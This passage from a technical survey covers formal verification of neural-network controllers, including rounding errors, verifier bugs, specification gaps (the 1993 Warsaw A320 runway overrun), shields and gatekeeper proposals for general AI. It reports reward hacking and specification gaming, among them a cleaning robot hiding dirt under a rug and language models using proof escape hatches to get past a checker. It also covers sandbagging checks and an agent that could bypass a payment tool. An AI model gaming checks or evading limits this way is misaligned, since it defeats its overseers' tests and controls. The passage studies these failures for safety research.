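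Cordeiro and colleagues add that the standard file format for networks doesn't record the order of operations, so a verifier can't determine what the machine will do. Daggitt and colleagues assume exact numbers for the cross-wind car and say that how best to handle rounding is an open problem. A safety layer avoids most of these problems because it corrects the network's output however that output was computed.

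To account for rounding, Murray bounds how far it can move the network's outputs and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. This still takes only milliseconds per image. Most of the networks lost few certificates, though the one for colour photographs lost noticeably more. The method excludes tanh because the software that computes it rounds.

### Proving safety with the errors included

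Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE to cover errors in sensing, computation and actuation while keeping its guarantee for unlimited time. The title refers to a game in which a good Demon chooses the controller's actions and a bad Angel chooses the errors. For an error ε of at most δ in the action, the method checks two conditions:

```
for every s in Inv, there is an action a such that
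for every ε up to δ, a + ε is in Safe(s)

for every s in Inv and every ε up to δ, N(s) + ε is in Safe(s)
```

The first condition is premise 3 with errors included. If it fails, no network can pass, so the designer has to change the model instead of retraining the network. The second condition concerns the network N, and existing verifiers can check it.

Their introductory example is a robot that drives towards a wall and chooses a new speed once per second. If it can't reverse, its only permitted speed at the wall is zero, and the slightest error pushes it into the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't solve this, because further small errors can still push the robot forward until it hits. The robot has to be able to reverse. At distance p from the wall, a suitable controller chooses the speed

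```
v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)
```

At the wall this gives a speed of −0.5, so the robot backs away. This margin allows for a sensor error of 0.25 and a speed error of 0.25. If the sensor reads 0.25 when the true distance is zero, the controller outputs a speed of −0.256, and even with the worst speed error the robot backs away at 0.006.

Once the designer knows that an error of 0.25 is safe, the computer's arithmetic doesn't need to be very precise. A tool called Daisy generated code with at most 17 bits per number, which took 30 clock cycles per decision, compared with 68 for the 32-bit version.

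Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to two cruise-control networks and to the two aircraft networks that had passed verification with exact numbers.

| Network | Proof with exact numbers | Proof with errors | Generating the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three choices | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
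| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

All four networks passed, but the original model for cruise control did not. It assumed the car would brake at exactly its maximum rate, so braking any less could cause a crash, as it would for the braking car at the edge of its invariant. Teuber and colleagues revised the model and proved the new version safe, and the existing network satisfied it.

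When a network chooses from a list, a tiny rounding error can change its decision if two choices have nearly equal scores. The proof can't prevent such changes, so it has to show that both choices are safe wherever rounding could swap them.

These results suggest that, for small networks, designers can close the arithmetic gap with a few extra hours of computing. But they have to use code generated for the purpose, and they still have to show that the real sensors and brakes stay within the assumed limits.

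### Verifier bugs and proof certificates

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. The designer can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but can't do the same when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this case. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs while answering correctly on nearly everything nearby, so that a quick search would not find the mistakes. The networks contain 206 of these hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports no counterexample where one is hidden must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. Marabou also provided the network half of the cross-wind car's proof. These bugs don't mean the car's proof is wrong, and because the network has only two inputs,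 a second verifier could check it with little computation.

The VNN-COMP competition exposes a false claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported proving every property in one set of problems. The claim was unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Under the current rules, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A team that wanted only to maximise its score would answer whenever it was more than 94% sure, which is far too little confidence for an aircraft. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for rounding when judging counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample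 that works only with the tolerance still earns points, but can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Proving an entire verifier correct would be "close to infeasible", according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). The alternative is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Take the two-neuron network from the section on verification, which always outputs u = −x. To prove that u + x never reaches 0.4, a certificate could list two cases:

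```
x ≥ 0:  the neurons return x and 0,   so u + x = 0;  a violation would need 0 ≥ 0.4
x ≤ 0:  the neurons return 0 and −x,  so u + x = 0;  a violation would need 0 ≥ 0.4
```

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that each ends in a contradiction, regardless of how the verifier found them.

Marabou can produce certificates, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that its built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic. Another group wrote a checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct, but it runs more slowly. Certificates for large networks can also become very long because they must cover many cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by removing steps that the final proof doesn't use, which adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural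 Networks* (2025) instead proves the property for a simplified network and proves that the simplification covers everything the original can do. It saves time by producing the certificate only after verification has succeeded.

A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding in the network. Murray's false certificates came from a program that used exact arithmetic and had no known bugs. They were false because they relied on the assumption that the network's arithmetic would be exact too.

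## Specifications that leave out real dangers

If the sensors, arithmetic and brakes all behave as the proof assumes, the machine never leaves Inv. It can still hurt someone, because Inv is only the designer's description of safety. The specification gap is the difference between that description and the safety people want. It affects type-based guarantees and separate verification equally.

A designer can leave out a hazard, rely on a measurement that can differ from the quantity it represents, write a condition that is right in one situation but harmful in another, or need a concept that nobody can define formally. Accidents often combine several of these faults, but each has a different remedy.

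### A hazard nobody wrote down

The cross-wind car's type doesn't limit how violently the car may swerve. In still air and with a perfect sensor, the controller can choose any next position within 1.25 units of the centre line. It may therefore send the car 1.2 units to the left, then 1.2 to the right, and so on for ever. When the current reading is 1.2 and the previous one is −1.2, this takes an output of −4.8, and the safety inequality allows it:

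```
−4.8 + 2 × 1.2 − (−1.2) = −1.2        (the limits are −1.25 and 1.25)
```

The car crosses the centre line at every step and would hit a cyclist riding beside it, yet every action has the safe type.

Once somebody notices the omission, the designer can limit the steering and find a new invariant to match. But a successful proof gives no sign that the property it proves is too weak, whereas a failed proof often points to a missing condition.

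### A measurement that stands in for the real thing

Formal conditions can only use quantities that the machine can measure or compute. The braking car's condition uses the gap to the obstacle, and a distance sensor at bumper height might measure that gap to the rear wheels of a lorry. If the lorry is carrying pipes that stick out 2 metres behind it, the car can stop a metre short of the wheels, as proved, and still hit the pipes with its windscreen. Allowing for sensor error in the proof would not have helped, because the sensor measured the distance to the wheels correctly and the designer had chosen the wrong distance.

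A learned safety test can likewise miss real dangers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as returning an output that passes a learned safety test but violates the true safety constraint. A type built on such a test would contain the unsafe output.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The aircraft's control logic, which used no neural network, worked as designed and delayed the braking.

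After touchdown, an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, its spoilers (panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift) and its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Full spoilers or reverse thrust could be disastrous in flight, so the A320 locks both until it detects that it is on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

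```
reversers:   both main landing-gear struts compressed
spoilers:    both main struts compressed,
             or both main wheels turning faster than 72 knots
```

Compressing a strut takes a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The crew couldn't override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They banked slightly to the right against the cross-wind, and the right wheels touched down well before the left.

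| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 | Right main wheels touch down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | Left main wheels touch down, and the lock releases |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | Full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
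| 15:34:22 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

In the nine seconds between the two touchdowns, the aircraft used 755 metres, over a quarter of the runway. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

Even a perfectly level landing would have delayed the braking, by about four seconds according to Leyman (1996) in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. Leyman estimated that when the nose wheel touched down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight and the wheels only 9.3, less than the 12.6 tonnes that the two struts need between them. The spoilers remove this lift and press the wheels onto the runway, but the logic would not extend them until the wheels were already carrying enough weight. The alternative condition, wheel speed, didn't help because the left wheels were in the air and, in Leyman's analysis, the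 right ones were sliding on standing water instead of spinning up.

Strut compression was a proxy for being on the ground, and it was reliable in only one direction:

```
both struts compressed  ⇒  on the ground              (needed for safety in flight)
on the ground           ⇒  both struts compressed     (needed for braking)
```

A proof that the reversers never deploy in flight needs only the first line, and that property held throughout the accident. The second line was false for nine seconds, and the condition that was right in flight did harm on the runway.

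The airline's manual also allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed in wind shear, if the runway was long enough, because a sudden loss of headwind is dangerous in the air. The extra speed lengthens the landing, though, and the investigators found that the manual gave pilots no way to work out by how much.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, when they could still have abandoned the landing and flown another approach. Leyman calculated how far from the start of the runway the aircraft would have stopped, given unlimited runway, if one factor had been different:

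| Change | Stopping point (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 |
| Approach no more than 20 knots too fast | 2,700 |
| No sliding on water, but the same delay | 2,910 |

The runway was 2,800 metres long, so either of the first two changes would have been just enough. But margins of 55 and 100 metres are small for a calculation in which Leyman had to estimate some of the aircraft's characteristics. He concluded that singling out one cause is not worthwhile.

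A fuller specification could have exposed the conflict at the design stage, but only if somebody had first added running off the runway to the list of harms. The invariant could then also have required that the aircraft always be able to stop before the end of the runway or take off again. With that invariant, Premise 3 would have required a permitted action for a fast aircraft on one set of wheels on a wet runway. The designer would have had to change the lock or prove that the aircraft could still take off.

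### Concepts with no definition in pixels

A designer who wants a car to brake for pedestrians knows which hazard to include, but a camera supplies only pixel values, and nobody has a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the self-driving car problem. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues more generally that writing a proper specification over a network's inputs is no easier than programming the solution directly.

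Researchers therefore often base specifications on examples. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so specifications approximate them with small regions around the training inputs. For the car, such a specification would require braking for the people in the training pictures, even if the pixels changed slightly, but not for anyone else.

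CAMUS proposes using a simulator as the definition. The designer describes a scene s as a list of objects and positions, and the simulator turns it into an image:

```
for every scene s with a pedestrian ahead:   network(render(s)) = brake
```

This condition is exact, because s records where the pedestrians are. But "pedestrian" means only what the simulator draws as one. If it never draws anyone in a wheelchair, the theorem doesn't cover people in wheelchairs. The verifier also needs a formal description of the rendering, which CAMUS leaves for later work. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator instead, which adds a statistical element to the analysis.

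*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to define a concept such as "pedestrian". A verifier can then check the property "whenever the specification network detects a pedestrian, the controller brakes", because it refers only to the inputs and outputs of two networks. But if both networks miss a person in dark clothing, the property still holds even though the car hits that person. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same people. The paper suggests that regulators could supply reference networks. That would give the industry one definition to test and improve, though the definition could still be wrong.

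Another option is to formalise only the parts of a concept that have a definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends this in its assessment of ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. A partial specification can list necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and changes to the input that should not affect the output, such as adding snow to a picture. Ordinary code can then decide the cases the specification covers, and the network decides the rest. The limits of this guarantee are clear, but the network still decides the hard cases.

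### Bugs in systems that had been proved correct

Ordinary software provides some evidence of what goes wrong after a successful proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months.

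| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted any program if the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server that could run a request twice still passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the computer network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Most came from false assumptions about the program's environment, such as that the computer network never loses or repeats a message. These are failures of premise 4. In a neural network controller, the corresponding code converts sensor readings into inputs for the neural network and passes its output to the steering.

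The two specification bugs belong to premise 5. IronFleet, a system built by verification researchers, contained code to recognise repeated requests, so that a request sent twice would run only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. The developers replied that they knew this and didn't count it as a bug, since they didn't understand the specified property to include it. They added a comment in the code to make this clear. An application programmer who expected each request to run only once could still have relied on a guarantee that didn't exist.

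The other specification bug, in a system called Chapar, was a typo. A test program was meant to check that if a user's post is visible, the photo uploaded before it is visible too. Instead, inside a branch that runs only when the post is visible, it checked the post again, so the check would always pass, even if the photo wasn't visible.

The proofs still appear to have been useful. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, although four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported in a single year. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the systems without proofs are much larger and have far more users. They think protocol bugs were absent because a verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a gap that misses it. The interface code has no such second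 check. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three verified systems, had no shim bugs. The study covered three research prototypes and 16 bugs, so its proportions are only a rough guide to other systems.

### Whether learning widens the gap

A programmer who forgot to forbid swerving would still be unlikely to write a controller that swerves at every step, because programmers have intentions they don't write into the specification. Training is guided only by the reward and the constraints, so if swerving has the safe type and earns slightly more reward, training will tend towards it.

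*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. Designing the reward carefully doesn't easily prevent this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows mathematically that seemingly natural ways of simplifying a reward often fail to rule it out.

There is also small-scale experimental evidence. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to travel clockwise around a track but stepped back and forth on one rewarding tile. It received more reward than an expert that went round as intended. The paper's remedy is to infer the missing constraints from the expert's behaviour.

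*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same credit as binning it. The robot also earns credit for picking dirt up, even if it never delivers it. When trained on the sensor's count alone, the robot covered two squares and delivered no dirt to the bin.

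Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending a run with undelivered dirt. In this small world, the penalties account for the whole difference between appearance and reality:

```
squares that stop looking dirty = deliveries + penalised acts
```

A hard limit of zero penalised acts would therefore guarantee that every square that stops looking dirty is really clean. The identity holds because dirt can leave the sensor's view only if the robot delivers, covers or carries it. If the robot could also push dirt under a door, the identity would fail and the robot would have another way to hide dirt.

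| | Sensor's count | Deliveries (of 4) | Squares covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalties | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Osei concludes that the constraint eliminated the cheating, but the paper's accounts show one penalised act in the constrained robot's final run. The robot covered nothing, so it must have picked up dirt without delivering it. The comparison is also uneven, because the constrained robot trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the robot without penalties never saw. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these demonstrations during training, and the constrained robot's performance fell back towards the other robot's. The demonstrations therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the penalties.

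These experiments show that training can find and use gaps the designer left. They don't show how much learning widens those gaps, because neither experiment compares a trained controller with a hand-written one under the same proved safety type. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. For a typed controller, the remedy for a flawed reward is to change it, and the remedy for too few constraints is to narrow the type.

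In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield did worse after it was removed than an agent that had never had one, even when they had lost 100 points of reward for each blocked action. With the shield on, all agents did about equally well. If a specification covers most versions of a hazard but omits one, a network trained with a shield may be poorly prepared for that version, though the experiment didn't test this.

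### Reading and correcting the specification

Defenders of formal methods can reply that people can at least read the specification. The cross-wind car's safety condition is one line long, while nobody can read a network of 20,000 nodes. A short condition also gives critics something specific to correct.

*AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026), a programmer's blog post, treats choosing and expressing a property as a separate problem from proving it. One demonstration checks whether a small network that adds numbers is "sandbagging", meaning that it pretends to be incompetent during tests. The network counts as honest if it makes at least one mistake in every context, including real use. A network that gets half its sums wrong in tests and only one wrong in real use would therefore pass, even though this is the behaviour the check is meant to detect. The designer could instead require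 similar error rates in all contexts.

Reading a specification works less well for finding what is missing from it. Fonseca and colleagues say that the gap in IronFleet's specification was not obvious to them at first, even though they were looking for gaps. The A320's conditions were also short, but to see the problem, a reader had to imagine a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway.

### Removing the hazards one can name

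An incomplete specification can still prevent the harms it does include. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery grid with lava on some squares. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. With a shield that limited the risk of each action, it slipped in only a few times and learned quickly. The protocol results of Fonseca and colleagues also support this point.

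The designer still has to list the hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) names this as the main downside of shielding, because the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. Removing one hazard can also make another worse. The A320's lock prevented reverse thrust in flight, but it also made it harder to stop on the runway. A partial guarantee is easiest to justify when the designer has also checked what the machine can no longer do.

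### Testing the specification itself

Designers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require whatever they broke. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that disabled the protection against repeated requests without making the proof fail. For the cross-wind car, a designer could substitute the swerving controller from the beginning of this section. The proof would still succeed, which would show that the type doesn't require smooth driving.

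Another way to test a specification is to try to prove something absurd from it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value. This confirmed that IronFleet's specification allowed a request to run repeatedly. They recommend that people who didn't write the specification write such tests.

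Both methods depend on someone suspecting the hazard. The damage tool could expose the hole in IronFleet because the programmers had already written the protection missing from the specification, which gave the tool something to disable. If neither the code nor the specification deals with a hazard, the tool finds nothing. Hazard analysis, in which engineers work through possible failures and their consequences, can find hazards that the tool misses because it doesn't start from the code. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds a search for unusual cases, an analysis of why each test passed or failed, and a run-time detector that triggers an emergency response in unfamiliar situations. The paper says it is less clear how to deal with cases unlike any known example.

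After the Warsaw accident, the investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override can help in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the specification, but it also permits the actions the lock was meant to prevent. Protection against reverse thrust in flight would then depend partly on the crew's judgement, and in Warsaw the crew believed that both sets of wheels were on the runway when only one was.

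## Whether the approach extends to general-purpose AI

The A320's lock only had to work for one machine doing one job, and its designers still missed a case. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that answers questions, writes software and operates other programs, can affect the world in far more ways. Some researchers nevertheless want these systems to have the same kind of guarantee as a small controller.

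### An action with a proof attached

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can demand a safety proof for every action an AI system recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works internally. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a three-part framework for such guarantees. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

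In a version known as a gatekeeper, the check happens whenever the system wants to act:

```
the AI proposes an action a and a proof p
if p proves that a meets the specification in the world model:   carry out a
otherwise:                                                       use the backup system
```

This is the dependent pair described earlier, but produced by an AI. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a simple separate program checks the proof, as with proof certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that this program needs only a few hundred lines of code, even if the proof was hard to find.

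The argument from safe actions to a safe system needs the same five premises as before:

| Premise | What has to supply it | In the cross-wind car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every action is permitted | Verifier | Safety layer, or Marabou's result |
| 2. Permitted actions preserve the invariant | Verifier, using the world model | Proof by induction |
| 3. A permitted action always exists | Backup system | Interval of width 2.5 |
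| 4. The running system matches the formal one | World model and run-time monitoring | Limits on wind and sensor error |
| 5. The invariant excludes the harms that matter | Safety specification | Staying within 3 units of the centre line |

None of the three components supplies premise 3. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they add a backup system that brings the machine into a safe state, usually by braking in the case of a car. The right backup action is less clear when the AI manages a hospital's drug supply, because cancelling all orders would also harm patients.

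For premise 4, Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that decides ten times per second makes 36,000 decisions per hour. If ε is one in a million, the bound is 96.5% after one hour and 70% after ten. A proof by invariant has no time limit, but confidence in its assumptions can still fall toward zero as the controller runs.

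They also rank specifications by the safety each kind would provide. The lowest level has no specification, and the highest encodes everything people might want in every situation. The cross-wind car's condition would be at level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Most of the proofs in the previous sections use specifications at about that level.

### Programs instead of actions

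A gatekeeper has to check a new proof for every action. The AI could instead write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. People check the proof once, and after that the program runs without the AI. For the cross-wind car, a language model could receive the safety inequality and return the program y − 2x, with a short proof that its output is always in the permitted interval.

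*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this method vericoding and tests it on thousands of tasks in three languages. One task is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be another such list, whose value is the sum of the two numbers.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
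|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Each model had five attempts at most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, but Verus programs also have to deal with integer overflow. In Lean, the model has to choose the proof steps itself, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on many Lean proofs about mathematics but few about programs.

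The models tested were from 2025, and the rates have probably risen since. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best single-model result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests.

A valid proof didn't always mean that the program did what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and task source. In roughly a quarter of them, the model had proved something other than the intended property, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or poorly translated from another language (another 15%). When a specification was weak, models often returned a trivial program that satisfied it. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

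Some models also tried to get around the checker, for instance by using the escape hatches described earlier, such as Lean's "sorry". Bursuc and colleagues wrote a separate test that rejects such answers. Anyone who accepts programs from an AI they don't trust needs a similar test and must also stop the AI from editing the specification.

Vericoding also can't replace a network whose task has no formal definition, such as recognising pedestrians. Most of the benchmark's tasks are small, with solutions of under 100 lines.

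A related idea is to extract a program from a network that has already learned the task. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote Python code for the same method, and then proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, and many tasks people use networks for have neither.

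### Well-typed code that is still wrong

Ordinary types are much easier to check than full specifications, and they can be enforced while a language model writes code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, using TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Before accepting each token, the small unit of text a model generates at each step, their method checks whether the code up to and including that token can still be completed into a program that typechecks. If it can't, the model has to choose another.

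In one example, the model CodeLlama was writing a function to test whether a piece of text is a whole number. It had converted the text into a number and was about to pass that number to a function that accepts only text. The method blocked the mistake, and the model converted the number back into text before passing it to the function.

Type errors caused 94% of the compilation errors in the models' unconstrained code. The constraint cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of programs that did what the task required rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. For example, if 60 out of 100 programs had worked before, 62 or 63 would work with the constraint.

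The gain is small because a TypeScript type specifies very little about what a function should do. The function in the example takes text and returns true or false, and a function that always returns true has the same type. Like the shape types for neural networks, these types can rule out mismatched parts but not wrong answers. The gain was larger, 37% on average, when the model repaired programs that didn't compile, presumably because type errors were a bigger part of the problem.

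A constraint can also make a model's output worse. Biagiola (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested seven language models with constraints that wrongly reject some valid programs. The models produced significantly fewer working programs with these constraints than without them, and in the worst case the share of working programs fell by 97%. The constraints forced the models to write code to which they would normally assign a very low probability, and the models often ran out of time.

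A gatekeeper could have the same problem. Its verifier will fail to prove that some safe actions are safe, and if it rejects the obvious way of doing a job, the AI has to look for a stranger one that the verifier can prove safe. The result is still safe according to the specification, but it may be useless, and it may be further from what the people who wrote the specification intended.

### Types for an agent's tools

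A language-model agent acts on the world through tools, which are functions that it calls by writing their names and inputs. A designer can give these inputs a safety type without having to model everything the agent might be trying to do. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and has b pounds left to spend. The payment tool could accept only

```
Safe(b) = { (supplier, amount) : supplier is on the approved list and 0 < amount ≤ b }
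```

After each payment, the tool subtracts the amount from b, the remaining budget. The invariant is that b never falls below zero, and the proof is simple arithmetic. If the budget is £1,000 and the agent pays £600, the next payment can be at most £400, whatever the agent has read or concluded. When b reaches zero, no payment is possible, so the agent must also be allowed to do nothing.

The guarantee requires every payment to go through this tool. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands on a computer, it might log in to the bank's website and pay from there. Two agents that each keep their own copy of b could together spend twice the budget. Both cases violate premise 4, and the designer can prevent them by removing other ways to pay and storing b in one place.

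Types of this kind can exclude harms that depend on the tool's inputs and on quantities the tool records, such as overspending, deleting files outside a certain folder, or sending a thousand emails in an hour. They can't exclude paying a forged invoice that appears to come from an approved supplier, because the supplier and the amount both look normal. The problem is worse for tools that accept free text. An email tool can restrict who receives a message, but the message is a string of characters, and no known type contains exactly the honest or harmless ones. The tool could block any message that contains a particular password, but the agent could still send the password backwards.

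### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, was to provide the largest test of the gatekeeper idea through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and wrote its founding thesis in early 2024.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme was to develop the mathematical tools, another to train AI systems to use them, and a third to apply the results.

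ARIA cancelled the training part and moved its £18 million, nearly a third of the total budget, to the tools. Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that, because AI had advanced faster than expected, improving the tools would now achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use them. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead.

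The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying large systems this way used to take too much human effort, but AI could greatly reduce it.

The change leaves the original claim untested. It doesn't show that gatekeepers fail technically, since neither of Ammann's reasons is a failed experiment. For machines such as industrial controllers, the new thesis still includes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. It no longer includes the plan to make this the standard way of using powerful AI in general.

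Verified infrastructure also protects against only some of the dangers. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but says that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. Verification makes a power station harder to hack, but it doesn't stop an AI from persuading the operators to shut the station down.

### Objections from physics and biology

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the rover Perseverance on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain kinds of bug, but it didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so removing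 all the software risk would still leave about four-fifths of the total.

This objection is about premise 4, and it applies to small machines too. Dickson concludes that the best one can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the system over a short period. But "a short period" is too pessimistic for a bounded machine with a proved invariant, even when the proof allows for sensor and brake errors.

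Omohundro makes a similar point in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can ever move, so nobody has to simulate its whole future. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems so that the proofs are manageable, rather than having to verify every possible system.

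Dickson's next two objections are about complexity. Dickson argues that finding out whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, they collected 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

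One commenter calls this a straw man, because the proposals include much simpler machines, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Omohundro suggests a synthesiser that makes only sequences with a digital signature from a safety authority. Safe(s) is then the set of signed sequences, and the proof is about cryptography and electronics, so it needs no model of the human body. People still have to decide which sequences are safe to sign, but they can be cautious and sign only sequences they understand.

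The straw man charge is only partly fair, though, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. That would require a model of how molecules cause disease, and Dickson's objection to it seems right. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal the state of a person's cells, and suggest estimating such facts from data with cautious allowances for uncertainty. By contrast, the braking car's initial state is just a gap and a speed, and the sensors only have to show that these are inside the invariant.

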